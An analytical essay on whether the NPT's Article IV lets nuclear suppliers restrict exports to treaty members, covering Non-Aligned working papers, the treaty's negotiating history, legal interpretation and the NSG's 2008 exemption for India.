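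The group is stricter still about countries outside the treaty. In paragraph 15 it says that some of these countries have obtained materials and know-how for nuclear weapons, "in particular from some nuclear-weapon States", and it calls for a complete ban on nuclear transfers to countries outside the treaty. It says the treaty already stipulates this ban, although Article III.2 permits safeguarded sales to them. The group wants tighter controls on these countries than the NSG, which made an exception for India in 2008.

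In paragraph 21 the group also endorses an earlier call for all members to ensure that their exports don't help anyone develop nuclear weapons, even indirectly. An exporter might say that it has to judge its customers to do this. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties responds in a later paper, *Safeguards* (2025). It argues that inspection under Article III provides "credible assurances", so suppliers should drop all restrictions on transfers to treaty members with comprehensive safeguards. It adds that voluntary measures must not become legal obligations. The additional protocol is the obvious example of such a measure, though the group doesn't name it.

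This is probably the weakest part of the movement's case. Inspectors can miss undeclared material under a comprehensive agreement alone, so an exporter that relies on one is trusting the buyer more than the phrase "credible assurances" suggests. The argument is stronger for the many countries that have also accepted an additional protocol, since even they should expect that any enrichment plant they import will be one they can run but not copy.

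The 2019 paper doesn't name the NSG or the Zangger Committee. It doesn't mention dual-use goods, even though the controls on those are the hardest to connect to the treaty. It gives no example of a refused sale and no estimate of how much trade the group's members have lost. Diplomatic papers are often vague, and some of the movement's own members belong to the clubs. Still, the paper is evidence that governments object to the restrictions, but not that the restrictions have done much harm.

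### How the wording has changed

In April 2025 the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties submitted a new version, also called *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2025). It leaves unchanged paragraphs 12, 14 and 20 of the 2019 version, which contain the core complaint about exports, the demand for open arrangements and the support for comprehensive safeguards, but several other paragraphs are firmer.

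The largest change is in paragraph 13, where the group now adds that Article IV is clear and leaves no room for other interpretations, or for conditions on peaceful uses by non-nuclear-weapon states. It says that using an interpretation as a pretext to prevent transfers is incompatible with the treaty's aims. In paragraph 3, the group objected in 2019 to measures that hamper the exercise of the right to peaceful uses, and in 2025 it also objected to measures that set conditions on that right. This is hard to reconcile with paragraph 13, where the group still accepts that the technology must be under safeguards, which is a condition.

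Paragraph 23 has also changed. In 2019 it referred to "attempts", but it now describes restrictions that are already in place and seriously hamper developing countries. The change may mean little, because the movement's safeguards paper of the same date still uses "attempts". The stronger wording was also in use by the 2022 Review Conference. *Will the 2026 NPT Rev Con Resolve the 'Inalienable Right to Nuclear Energy' Dilemma?* (Pandey, 2026) quotes a Non-Aligned complaint from that conference about "politically motivated restrictions".

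Indonesia spoke for the movement at the 2026 conference. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties' *Statement by The Delegation of the Republic of Indonesia* (2026) complains of "non inclusive and targeted export control regimes", which comes closer to naming the supplier clubs than either working paper does. It also asks the conference to reject "any restrictions" on exchanges for peaceful uses, whereas the 2025 paper limited this request to restrictions that conflict with treaty obligations. But elsewhere the statement objects only to "undue restrictions", so a delegate could quote it to oppose either all restrictions or only undue ones.

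The statement has a new paragraph on small modular reactors, which are smaller than ordinary power reactors and which companies hope to build largely in factories. The group says their development should not "hamper, condition, or redefine" access to nuclear energy or create new benchmarks that put developing countries at a disadvantage. The group is trying to prevent conditions on a technology that few countries have bought yet.

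The 2026 wording is looser on countries outside the treaty. The group now calls for a ban on transfers to states that are not parties "and whose nuclear facilities are not subject to" IAEA safeguards. A non-party that had put its facilities under safeguards could argue that this ban doesn't cover it, which it could not have argued from the 2019 text. The group may have made the change by accident when shortening a paper into a speech.

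### Four different complaints

These claims amount to four complaints, and each would need a different remedy.

| Complaint | Main paragraphs in 2019 | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| **Substance:** suppliers ask treaty members for more than the treaty does | 8, 9, 12, 13, 23 | Fewer conditions on sales to members |
| **Procedure:** sellers write the rules without the buyers | 9, 14 | Open membership, or rules that all members negotiate |
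| **Discrimination:** suppliers favour some countries over others without good reason | 11, 12, 14, 15 | Consistent rules for members and stricter ones for outsiders |
| **Unmet assistance:** rich countries give too little help | 4, 6, 10, 16 | More money, training and equipment |

Admitting every treaty member to the NSG would settle the complaint about procedure, but if the enlarged group decided to keep the 2011 criteria, a buyer without an additional protocol or a regional alternative still couldn't get an enrichment plant. If the present members instead scrapped the criteria and kept the group closed, the same buyer might get its plant, but its government would have no say in the next set of rules.

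Discrimination is a separate objection, because suppliers could reduce it by becoming stricter. For example, they could withdraw a special exemption from a country outside the treaty, but this would not help any developing country inside it obtain a reactor. In paragraph 11, the movement asks for preferential treatment for non-nuclear-weapon states in the treaty, especially developing ones, rather than identical treatment for everyone. Its 2025 safeguards paper also asks the five nuclear-weapon states to accept full-scope safeguards. The treaty itself creates that inequality, so the suppliers could not remove it by changing their guidelines.

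The complaint about assistance is the easiest for suppliers to accept. A hospital that cannot afford a radiotherapy machine gains nothing from looser export controls. In both 2025 and 2026 the movement asked for a higher target for the IAEA's Technical Cooperation Fund, so that the agency could carry out unfunded projects. Britain acknowledged in the 2026 debate that the number of such projects was growing. But more aid would not give buyers a seat in the NSG or change its criteria, so a supplier cannot answer complaints about membership or criteria by listing the training courses it offers.

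The movement itself makes the four easy to confuse. Paragraph 12 alone covers export limits, conditions on IAEA aid, and the need for good faith and non-discrimination.

### Where members differ

Iran takes the most absolute position. It has regularly submitted its own papers on Article IV alongside the movement's. In one from March 2026, which Pandey quotes, it says the right covers all peaceful nuclear activities, "including enrichment and reprocessing". Replying at the conference to Western criticism after American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear facilities, Iran rejected "any conditionality for peaceful uses". It pointed out that the treaty sets no numerical limit on enrichment, and concluded that enriching uranium to 60 per cent is not in itself prohibited.

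The movement has never gone quite that far in these papers. It accepts safeguards and quotes the treaty's requirement that peaceful uses conform with Articles I and II, though its 2025 additions about conditions bring it closer to Iran's language. But Iran is a poor example of the complaint about suppliers because, as Pandey notes, the dispute over its programme is about enrichment it developed at home, not export controls.

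Cameroon made a more moderate proposal in the same session. It wanted the conference to state that any measure limiting the right "must be justified under the provision of the treaty" and face periodic review by the members. It also proposed politically but not legally binding guidelines to prevent discriminatory refusals. Suppliers could keep their controls but would have to justify them to their customers. This would largely answer the complaint about procedure without requiring suppliers to sell enrichment plants.

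South Africa belongs to both the Non-Aligned Movement and the supplier clubs. *Working papers submitted to the 2025 NPT Preparatory Committee*, a list kept by the disarmament monitoring group Reaching Critical Will, shows it as a co-sponsor of the Zangger Committee's paper on export procedures. At the same meeting, the movement asked for control arrangements open to all. A government could hold both views, since the committee stays close to Article III.2 and a critic of the NSG's 2011 criteria might accept the trigger list. But South Africa is also in the NSG, where any member could have blocked those criteria by withholding its consent.

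Brazil, an observer in the movement and a member of the NSG, is in a similar position. In the 2026 debate, it objected to the phrase "highest levels" of safety and security. Brazil said that countries disagree about what counts as highest, especially when judging one another, and proposed returning to the 2010 wording, "appropriate and effective levels". Argentina agreed. Both countries can sell nuclear technology, but they were still wary of vague standards that other governments might apply to them.

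Egypt seems to give disarmament and the Middle East higher priority than supply. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2022 NPT Review Conference* lists a national paper on peaceful uses from each of Algeria, Iran and Brazil, but none from Egypt. Egypt joined Brazil, South Africa and three other countries in a paper on disarmament, and the Arab Group, to which it belongs, submitted one on the Middle East. The lists for 2023 and 2025 show no separate Egyptian paper on Article IV either. Working papers are only a rough guide to a government's priorities, but these suggest that Egypt is content to let the movement speak for it on supply.

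The United Arab Emirates and Iran are at opposite ends of the movement's range of views on export controls. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing on its own territory in its 2009 nuclear cooperation agreement with the United States, and it follows the NSG's guidelines from outside the group. In a May 2025 statement, the UAE (2025) listed "stringent export controls" among the measures needed to strengthen non-proliferation. Like Nigeria and the Philippines, which are also in the movement, it works with Australia, Canada, Germany, Japan and others in the Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Initiative.

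None of this strictly contradicts the movement's papers. In paragraph 9, the group defends members' right to develop a full national fuel cycle "if they so decide", and the Emirates decided not to. A government can support that right in a joint paper and still give it up when it negotiates for a reactor.

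## Whether the treaty forbids the suppliers' conditions

The United Arab Emirates chose not to use a right. The legal question is harder when a government wants to keep the option of using it. If that government belongs to the NPT, has comprehensive safeguards and can pay, may suppliers still refuse it because it has no additional protocol, or because they would rather not spread enrichment plants at all?

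Both sides tend to answer in terms of "the right to nuclear energy", which combines several questions. A treaty member has a strong legal case that it may develop peaceful nuclear technology, including enrichment, but a weak case that any particular government must sell it that technology. It is less clear whether suppliers may agree in advance on which sales to refuse, and lawyers have written less about that question.

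### How lawyers interpret a treaty

Most international lawyers start with the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. Under Article 31, they read a treaty in good faith, giving its words their ordinary meaning in context and in light of the treaty's object and purpose. They also consider the parties' later agreements about what the treaty means, and later practice that shows such agreement. Under Article 32, they can use the negotiating record to confirm this reading or to choose a meaning when the words remain ambiguous.

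The Vienna Convention was adopted a year after the NPT and does not apply retroactively, and two leading suppliers, the United States and France, have never joined it. But international courts treat Articles 31 and 32 as customary law, which binds states outside the convention too.

The method still leaves plenty of room for disagreement, especially over "object and purpose", and an interpreter who has already picked a side can follow the rules and get the preferred result. Joyner, who based a 2011 book on these rules, thinks the NPT has three equal purposes: non-proliferation, disarmament and peaceful use. He argues that American officials wrongly treated non-proliferation as the main one, above all between 1998 and 2008. In the 2005 statement published by New Paradigms Forum, the State Department official Christopher Ford told the Review Conference that the treaty's non-proliferation goals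 "must be foremost". The treaty does not rank its purposes. Its title and first three articles give Ford some support, but the preamble affirms that the benefits of peaceful technology should be available to all parties.

Article IV.2 is also ambiguous, since "fullest possible exchange" could describe almost any level of trade. The negotiating record helps in interpreting it.

### What the negotiators added and left out

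The United States and the Soviet Union drafted the treaty together, but other governments got them to change this part of it. Mohamed Shaker, an Egyptian diplomat who took part in the talks, shows in his history *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1980) that the first sentence of Article IV.2 grew considerably in nine months.

| Draft | What members would have |
|---|---|
| August 1967 | A right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of information |
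| January 1968 | A right to take part in the fullest possible exchange of scientific and technological information |
| Final text, mid-1968 | The same right, plus an undertaking to facilitate the exchange, which now covers equipment and materials too |

Mexico prompted the change in January. Nigeria then proposed replacing the right to participate with an undertaking to facilitate. Its delegate argued that a right to participate meant little unless the countries that could give it effect had promised to take part. Italy wanted the treaty to protect an "inalienable right" to acquire nuclear materials and equipment. It had little fuel of its own and remembered struggling to get German coal during the Second World War.

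The United States at first turned both of them down. The Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament's *Final Verbatim Record of the Three Hundred and Seventy-Eighth Meeting* (1968) records the reply of William Foster, the American delegate, in Geneva on 13 March. He told Nigeria that an obligation of this kind "must of necessity be a general one", and that the next sentence of the article already obliged members to cooperate. He told Italy that its amendment was unnecessary because this duty to cooperate "would include the supply of nuclear materials for peaceful purposes". His answer to Italy helps buyers more than later American accounts suggest, because he described supply as part of the duty when speaking to governments he wanted to sign the treaty.

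Negotiations moved to the UN General Assembly that spring, where the United States accepted much of what it had called unnecessary in March. The final text combined Nigeria's undertaking with the existing right and added "equipment" and "materials" to satisfy Italy and others. On 31 May the American delegate called the result "a commitment to action" by the nuclear powers and all others able to contribute. The Assembly's resolution commending the treaty stated that signatories "will be able to acquire" nuclear materials and equipment for peaceful purposes. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World*, American officials tried to prevent Mexican amendments during this debate but only partly succeeded.

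The failure of some proposals helps the suppliers' case. Mexico suggested adding a right of "access" to the right to participate, but the final article does not contain it. Italy proposed a right to acquire materials, but the final article mentions materials only in a sentence about exchange. In 1967 Italy also proposed that the nuclear-weapon states commit to transferring certain amounts of fissionable material to other countries. Delegates praised the idea, but Shaker writes that the committee never seriously examined it.

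Romania wanted to add "on a basis of equality" before "without discrimination" in the non-discrimination clause. The Canadian delegate replied that the two phrases meant the same thing, and Romania did not pursue the change. The exchange gives a buyer some reason to read the clause as a promise of equality among members, but it leaves open whether equality means the same rules for everyone or comparable access.

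In *The Right to Peaceful Use of Nuclear Energy*, Goodman (2026), a former State Department official who worked on NPT reviews for three decades, argues persuasively that the negotiators left Article IV unspecific on purpose. He points out that they did not adopt proposals for rights to fuel-cycle technology and obligations to supply fuel. Goodman also argues that American statements about permitted fuel-cycle activities are authoritative, because the United States and the Soviet Union wrote the text and decided how to answer amendments. But an interpreter looks for what all the parties agreed, and two drafters cannot decide that for everyone else. If American statements do deserve special weight, so does the American statement about a commitment to action.

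The Federation of American Scientists' *Fighting Proliferation* is also cautious. It accepts that the treaty's framers encouraged the sharing of peaceful nuclear energy, but suggests that Articles I and II arguably balanced this. The record supports both points, which is partly why people have long been able to quote it selectively.

### The right to develop the technology

The treaty does not mention enrichment, and the Carnegie Endowment (2006), an American think tank, points out that it does not mention separating plutonium either. In international law, a state may generally do what no rule forbids, so this omission helps a government that wants to build its own plant.

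The negotiators also banned a technology that had peaceful uses. Articles I and II cover all nuclear explosive devices, including those that engineers hoped to use for digging canals. Brazil twice tried and failed to have Article IV protect a right to develop them. The negotiators wrote no similar ban on enrichment, though they knew it could produce material for bombs.

Goodman, who is unsympathetic to the Article IV complaint, strengthens the buyer's case here. He writes that the United States told other governments during the negotiations that the treaty would allow them to enrich uranium and stockpile the product under safeguards. The Johnson administration told the Senate the same thing in 1968. Goodman also cites a 2025 article by Henry Sokolski and Sharon Squassoni, whose title states that the treaty doesn't guarantee a right to make nuclear fuel. That is literally true, but the treaty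 leaves governments free to make fuel, so they don't need a guarantee.

In a 2004 working paper that Maletta and colleagues describe, France took a narrower view, arguing that the right of access covered only non-sensitive items. This reading is weak, since the negotiators could easily have written such an exception into the treaty and didn't. France also suggested reviewing the balance of the NSG's rules so that they would not be "unduly stringent" on non-sensitive equipment. A country seeking an ordinary reactor component could therefore cite France against suppliers' restrictions.

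States are free to develop nuclear technology only if they keep it peaceful. Goodman accepts a presumption that safeguarded activities are peaceful, but says it no longer holds if a state diverts material or works in secret. He gives the example of Iran, where inspectors in 2003 found undeclared nuclear activities. Pandey, who is more sympathetic to Iran, writes that it challenged a norm of denying enrichment, and that the 2015 nuclear deal then normalized its enrichment under safeguards. The deal shows that several suppliers could accept a safeguarded enrichment programme. But it was a bargain with one country, so it is weak evidence of what the treaty's other members think Article IV means.

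Even a clear right to build an enrichment plant would not oblige anyone to help. Article IV.1 is a savings clause, which only stops governments from arguing that the treaty's other articles remove the right. A government can refuse an export under its own licensing law without interpreting the treaty.

Joyner's 2011 blog post argued that requiring an additional protocol and similar conditions unlawfully restricted the right in Article IV.1, but only "arguably" breached Article IV.2. This is a problem for his argument because Article IV.2, which places duties on the countries that have something to export, is the better basis for a complaint about exports.

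### Whether a government has to sell

Joyner relied on Article IV.2 in *Why Nuclear Supplier States are in Collective Breach of the NPT*, a 2013 Arms Control Law post that quotes at length from one of his earlier books. He argues that because promises of help with peaceful technology are among the main things the non-nuclear-weapon states received in the treaty's bargain, lawyers should read those promises broadly, to cover fuel, reactors and the design information a country needs to make its own.

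Joyner is right that Article IV.2 is binding. Its verbs are "undertake" and "shall", and the Americans themselves called it a commitment. The bargain is a less reliable guide to how much the article requires, because members get another benefit from the treaty that Joyner leaves out. Their neighbours also renounce nuclear weapons, which benefits even a country that never imports a reactor.

In 1969 the US Atomic Energy Commission told the Senate that Article IV would not oblige the country to start costly new programmes or "to meet all requests and demands". Nor would it override American atomic energy law or stop the government from deciding case by case how to cooperate with others. Joyner objects that this would make the bargain "severely one sided", because the suppliers' duty would depend on what each of them decides, while the duty to renounce weapons would remain absolute and subject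 to inspection.

This is his best argument, and it works against any supplier that claims complete discretion, because a promise that can be ignored at will is hardly a promise. But the commission claimed only that it could refuse particular requests. A government can be bound to help and still choose which projects to help with, just as a charity can be bound to spend its money on the poor without owing it to any one applicant. The treaty is also lopsided elsewhere, notably on disarmament, so a lopsided result does not prove that an interpretation is wrong.

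The testimony has limited value as legal evidence. Officials gave it to their own legislature after the treaty had opened for signature, whereas the "commitment to action" statement was addressed to the governments deciding whether to accept the text. Shaker quotes similar testimony from Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman, who expected countries to cooperate only as far as they were able and thought reciprocity might well play a part. But Jamaica and some others held at the United Nations that the exchange need not be reciprocal. Goodman adds that the United States made clear that the undertaking would not override export controls or compel suppliers to provide anything. This would carry more weight than the Senate testimony if American officials said it to the other negotiators, who could then have objected.

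Joyner concludes from these premises that suppliers should sell a non-nuclear-weapon state in the treaty what it asks for, provided it has comprehensive safeguards and inspectors have produced no objective evidence that its declarations are incorrect or that it has diverted material.

Joyner's rule would be easy to apply, but it is hard to find in the treaty. It would turn "facilitate" into nearly "supply on request", although the negotiators declined to include even a right of access. It would also make inspectors' findings the only permitted reason for doubting a buyer, even though inspectors can miss an undeclared plant. Joyner lets the "most broadly agreed" terms in the NSG guidelines supplement his rule but doesn't identify them. In 2011 he criticized suppliers for making sales depend on compliance with a safeguards agreement, which is hard to reconcile with his own test.

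Joyner's main example is South Korea, which in 2013 wanted American enrichment and reprocessing technology that the United States was unwilling to provide. He called South Korea a member in good standing and concluded that refusals like this broke the treaty. But Handl (2010), in *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime*, mentions South Korean scientists' experiments that had produced uranium enriched to near weapons grade, and treats the case as less serious than those of Libya or Iraq. Anyone writing a rule based on inspectors' evidence would have to decide how long such an episode counts against a country, and whether it matters who ordered the work. Joyner wanted to take judgements like these away from suppliers.

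Suppliers have several replies. Ford argued in 2005 that the phrase "fullest possible" acknowledges that cooperation may be limited. He also said that Article IV does not compel anyone to cooperate with a given state or provide a particular kind of help, and that there is "no right to receive any particular nuclear technology". The negotiating record supports him on this. He was less convincing when he said that export controls, the NSG guidelines, sanctions and efforts to stop the spread of enrichment were not "in any way" inconsistent with Article IV. Whether a measure is consistent depends on what it does and to whom, so a blanket assurance about all of them proves very little.

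Ford also defended President George W. Bush's proposal to sell enrichment and reprocessing equipment only to countries that already had full-scale plants. He said compliant members would face "no real or imagined discrimination". But the proposal would have treated two members with equally good records differently if only one had already built a full-scale plant. The criteria the NSG adopted in 2011 are easier to defend on this point, because a newcomer can in principle meet them.

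Another reply is that Article III.2 sets a minimum, since promising not to export without safeguards does not oblige a supplier to export whenever there are safeguards. According to a declassified history released by the US State Department, a Soviet compromise draft of September 1967 had almost the same wording. This reply shows that Article III.2 leaves room for further conditions, but those conditions could still conflict with Article IV.2.

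That draft also contained an early version of Article III.3. The United States proposed its language about not hampering development while trying to make safeguards acceptable to its European allies. Buyers who quote the paragraph against exporters are therefore using it for a new purpose. They could fairly reply that Foster also quoted it to reassure Italy about supplies, but he was telling Italy that inspections would not interfere with trade, not that suppliers would have to waive other conditions.

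The suppliers' strongest legal argument is the duty under Article I not to help a non-nuclear-weapon state build a bomb, because a government with that duty can't ignore evidence about what a buyer intends. Ford listed the warning signs he had in mind:

- undeclared facilities
- purchases through front companies or with false papers
- heavier security than a civilian plant needs
- a pattern of safeguards violations that looks deliberate
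- systematic deception of inspectors
- a nuclear programme that makes little sense for peaceful purposes

A supplier that finds several of these has good reason to refuse, and may even have a duty to.

This argument has limits too. Article I binds only the five nuclear-weapon states, so it does not directly cover Germany, Japan or the Netherlands. Since 2004, a binding Security Council resolution has required every state to have export controls, but it does not prescribe the NSG's terms. More importantly, Ford's warning signs are all facts about a particular buyer. They justify refusing a country that shows them, but do much less to justify refusing every country without an additional protocol, including those that show no warning signs.

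A supplier could answer that it needs the protocol to find out whether there are undeclared facilities. This seems reasonable for an enrichment plant, but it would be a poor excuse for withholding medical isotopes, and the NSG doesn't ask for the protocol there. Handl thinks the treaty may not strictly require the protocol, but says that accepting one would still fit the treaty's spirit. A condition of sale also differs from a legal duty, because a government that dislikes the condition can keep its existing safeguards and do without the purchase.

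Article IV.2 probably requires suppliers to make a serious effort to share peaceful technology and to have a reason connected with the treaty when they refuse. It doesn't entitle a buyer to a particular machine. A government with a large nuclear industry would have trouble defending a refusal of all exports to compliant developing countries if it was protecting its own companies. It would have a fairly good defence if it sold those countries fuel and reactors, paid for training and refused only enrichment plants.

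### When the sellers agree in advance

One refusal does not end the exchange if the buyer can go to another country, but when all the main sellers adopt the same condition, a buyer that cannot meet it may be unable to buy elsewhere. "Fullest possible exchange" describes an overall level of cooperation, so the combined effect of the refusals is relevant in a way it wouldn't be if the treaty only regulated individual sales.

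The treaty does not forbid suppliers to consult one another, and they could hardly have applied Article III.2 consistently without doing so. Joyner writes of a "collective breach", but the NSG has no legal personality, so a complainant would have to accuse particular governments and identify how each broke its own promises.

The Atomic Energy Commission and Ford both defended a government's right to decide for itself whom to help. That defence can be used against the suppliers when they follow a group rule. Suppose the Netherlands has studied a buyer carefully and is satisfied that it could safely have an enrichment plant. Under the 2011 criteria, the Netherlands should still refuse if the buyer has neither an additional protocol nor a regional arrangement. Its reason would then be its agreement with other sellers rather than its own judgement of the buyer.

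The NSG can reply that its guidelines are voluntary, so the Dutch government still makes the decision. That is correct in law, although the guidelines would have little purpose if governments didn't expect each other to follow them. A better reply is that a common rule can protect the exchange. If exporters worried that their competitors were selling recklessly, some might stop selling sensitive goods, and governments might trust nuclear commerce less. Goodman reports a version of this argument, that controls help cooperation by building confidence that buyers will not misuse it. The legal answer depends on whether they do, which is partly a question of fact. A duty to facilitate is easy to reconcile with a shared condition that makes more trade possible, but not with one that mainly keeps newcomers out.

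Buyers therefore have a stronger argument against coordinated refusals than against individual ones, though it is not decisive. The argument is strongest when suppliers adopt a fixed rule without consulting the countries it affects, and when the rule has little to do with the risk of a particular sale.

### Whether conference texts have settled the meaning

This analysis could change if any Review Conference text counts as a later agreement about the treaty's meaning, because Article 31(3) of the Vienna Convention requires interpreters to consider such agreements. Members have adopted several conference texts by consensus since 1975. In 2018 the International Law Commission, the UN's body of legal experts, concluded that a decision by a conference of parties can count if it expresses agreement in substance about a treaty's meaning, whatever its form and even if it was adopted by consensus.

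The conference texts could therefore count in interpreting the treaty, but most are too general to settle whether it forbids the suppliers' conditions. Shaker quotes the 1975 conference as noting with satisfaction that nobody had identified anything in the treaty as affecting the inalienable right. This statement was about the treaty, not the suppliers, who had barely begun to meet in London. In 2010 the members agreed to respect each country's choices about peaceful uses and its fuel-cycle policies. That supports a government that wants to build its own enrichment plant, but it doesn't require anyone else to supply the parts, and a supplier could argue that refusing to export is also a national choice.

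The 1995 conference was more specific, deciding that new supplies of nuclear material and specially designed equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states should require full-scope safeguards. The word "should" makes this a policy more than a definition of Article IV, but governments are unlikely to have adopted it if they thought such a condition violated the treaty. Since then it has been very hard to argue that suppliers break Article IV by requiring full-scope safeguards.

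The suppliers have no comparable text for the additional protocol. Handl describes the disagreement at the 2010 conference as unbridgeable. Western governments and the nuclear-weapon states wanted to treat the protocol as the standard for verification, while most non-nuclear-weapon states insisted that it was voluntary. The treaty's members encouraged one another to adopt it but did not make it a condition of supply. A year later the NSG added the protocol to its enrichment criteria on its own authority.

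A failed conference contributes even less to interpreting the treaty. The American representative, Sanders, said in her *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty Review Conference closing statement* (2005) that members had explored how the right to peaceful uses depended on Articles I, II and III, but acknowledged that they had not reached consensus. Such debate shows what governments think, and here they disagreed. Goodman believes that only text which quotes or refers to the treaty without elaboration can now get consensus on these rights. If so, future conferences will produce almost no agreed interpretation, even though they will agree on plenty of language.

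The suppliers might instead point to decades of practice. The Carnegie Endowment writes that the rules for managing nuclear technology "have evolved through negotiation and custom". But practice counts under Article 31(3) only if it shows that the parties agree on what the treaty means, and many of them have objected in writing throughout. The Non-Aligned working papers therefore have a legal use even when they repeat old paragraphs and name no refused sale, because they make it harder for suppliers to claim that everyone has accepted their conditions. But the objections can't establish the movement's own reading, since the suppliers reject it just as consistently.

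### Why no court has ruled

The NPT has no clause that sends disputes to the International Court of Justice, so a buyer would need another basis for suing. States can accept the court's general jurisdiction by making a declaration, but among the five nuclear-weapon states only Britain has one in force. Since 2017 Britain's declaration has excluded disputes connected with nuclear weapons unless the other four states also accept the court's jurisdiction over the dispute. Several other suppliers, including Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, have made declarations with exceptions, as have some developing countries. A case between the Philippines and the Netherlands, for example, is conceivable.

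The buyer would then have to show that it had a specific dispute with the seller. The Marshall Islands failed to do this when it sued Britain over the NPT's disarmament clause. In 2016 the court dismissed the case because it found that the two governments had no legal dispute when the Marshall Islands filed it, and that general statements at international conferences were not enough to establish one. A movement that complains about "restrictions" without naming an exporter or a refused licence would face the same problem. A single government could build a better case around one refusal, but it would be suing a country from which it presumably still hoped to buy.

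The General Assembly could get an answer more easily, since it can vote to ask the court for an advisory opinion without the suppliers' consent. It did this in the 1990s on the legality of nuclear weapons, and the judges interpreted the NPT's disarmament clause in their response. Non-Aligned countries make up well over half of the Assembly, but the Assembly has never asked a similar question about Article IV. Some of these countries sell nuclear technology and might not welcome the answer. The others may prefer to keep making their argument at every Review Conference rather than risk a ruling that suppliers have discretion.

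## Exceptions and unequal treatment

Suppliers that are legally free to choose their customers can still choose unfairly. A government that has opened all its nuclear material to inspection might accept that nobody will sell it an enrichment plant, as long as similar countries are also refused. It has a stronger complaint if a country outside the treaty, or a closer ally of the seller, gets easier terms. The Non-Aligned states make this complaint in general terms, but the cases behind it differ in who gained, which rule the suppliers bent and how well they can justify doing so.

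### How India got its exemption

India tested again in 1998 and declared itself nuclear-armed. It still counted as a non-nuclear-weapon state under the NPT, so the NSG's 1992 rule on comprehensive safeguards continued to bar most trigger-list sales to it.

In 2005 the United States and India announced that they would negotiate a nuclear cooperation agreement, which would be of little use unless the NSG relaxed this rule. Mark Hibbs, a specialist in nuclear trade at the Carnegie Endowment, writes in *A More Geopoliticized Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Hibbs, 2017) that the United States first considered asking the group to lift the rule if India met specific criteria. But the United States, France and Russia all hoped to sell to India, and they ended up insisting on an exception for India alone, with no criteria. This left other countries with no criteria they could try to meet to get the same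 treatment.

The group had 45 members at the time, and any of them could block the proposal. A two-day meeting in August 2008 ended without agreement, according to RIA Novosti's *Nuclear Suppliers Group refuses to approve uranium sales to India* (2008). The members met again in Vienna on 4 September. According to an account published by Pacific Forum (2019), the main remaining dispute was whether the text should end all cooperation automatically if India tested another weapon. On 5 September the Indian foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, restated India's commitments, and the chief American negotiator said this gave the talks "necessary reassurance and momentum". The talks continued until 2:30 a.m. Switzerland and New Zealand accepted a revised text, but Austria and Ireland still held out, reportedly with encouragement from China.

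On 6 September, the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *NSG Public Statement* (2008) announced that the members had adopted the American proposal by consensus. The Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF) said that the United States had used "strong-arm pressure" on six governments that openly opposed the deal. Hibbs also describes American diplomatic pressure on states with reservations. The consensus shows only that no government was willing to block the exemption, and some of the 45 may still have thought it was a bad idea.

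### What India gave and what it received

The exemption itself, in the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008), lets members sell India trigger-list and dual-use goods for peaceful use in civilian facilities under IAEA safeguards. In return it takes note of steps that India had "voluntarily taken". India had undertaken to:

- separate its civilian nuclear facilities from its military ones, in phases, under a safeguards agreement that the IAEA's board had approved that August
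- sign an additional protocol for the civilian facilities
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from countries that did not already have it
- control its own exports and follow the NSG's guidelines
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests
- work towards a treaty to stop the production of material for weapons

The NSG waiver does not specify what happens if India conducts another nuclear test, as Rediff's *No direct reference to nuclear tests in NSG waiver document* (2008) noted. It provides for consultations under paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which allows suppliers to agree on a response to a buyer's nuclear explosion, including an end to transfers. A joint response would require their agreement, so a supplier with half-built reactors in India could hold it up, though any government could stop its own sales.

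India kept its weapons, chose which of its plants to list as civilian, and could go on making plutonium and highly enriched uranium in the rest. Imported fuel might help it do so, because uranium bought for power stations leaves more of India's own for military use. Yet India could buy most of the same goods as a treaty member that had renounced weapons and accepted comprehensive safeguards. In *Toward a Nuclear Suppliers Group Policy* (2016), Hibbs records that non-nuclear-weapon states objected to the exemption, officially or unofficially, at the 2010 and 2015 Review Conferences. He adds that they suspected powerful, nuclear-armed suppliers of acting out of expediency.

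India is still at a disadvantage to some treaty members in buying enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The exemption left this equipment under the group's ordinary rules for sensitive exports, which have required NPT membership since 2011. Only treaty members that meet all the criteria can now be eligible for an enrichment plant, which excludes India.

The exemption has also produced less trade than its supporters expected. President George W. Bush's administration argued that it would lead to sales of American reactors, but according to the Arms Control Association (2026), an American research and advocacy group, no US company has sold India one since. India has mainly bought uranium from countries including Kazakhstan and Canada, and more Russian reactors for its plant at Kudankulam. This weakens the commercial case for the exemption, but it does little to address the objection of a treaty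 member that considers the exemption unfair.

WILPF went further and said that the exemption violated the NPT. That claim is hard to reconcile with Article III.2, which permits safeguarded sales to countries outside the treaty. The critics' better argument rests on the 1995 Review Conference's decision that new supplies to non-nuclear-weapon states should require full-scope safeguards. Thirteen years later, the suppliers waived that policy for one country without consulting the treaty's other members, many of whom opposed any nuclear sales to countries outside it.

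### The case for making an exception

India was not going to join the treaty, because it would have had to disarm first. If the suppliers had insisted on full-scope safeguards, they would probably not have got even the partial ones. The exemption brought more of India's civilian reactors under inspection. In its annual report for 2025, the IAEA concluded that the material and facilities under safeguards in India were still in peaceful use, but this conclusion doesn't cover the plants that inspectors don't visit.

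India also agreed to follow the suppliers' guidelines, after many years of regarding such controls as neocolonial. This is a gain if one sees India as a future exporter, because it could otherwise undercut everyone else's rules.

Some of India's other commitments were worth less. India had already stopped nuclear testing, as the suppliers acknowledged when they wrote of it "continuing" its moratorium. Hibbs calls India's eventual additional protocol "extremely limited in scope", and the Arms Control Association reports similar criticism. Because India is outside the NPT, it didn't have to accept the whole model protocol.

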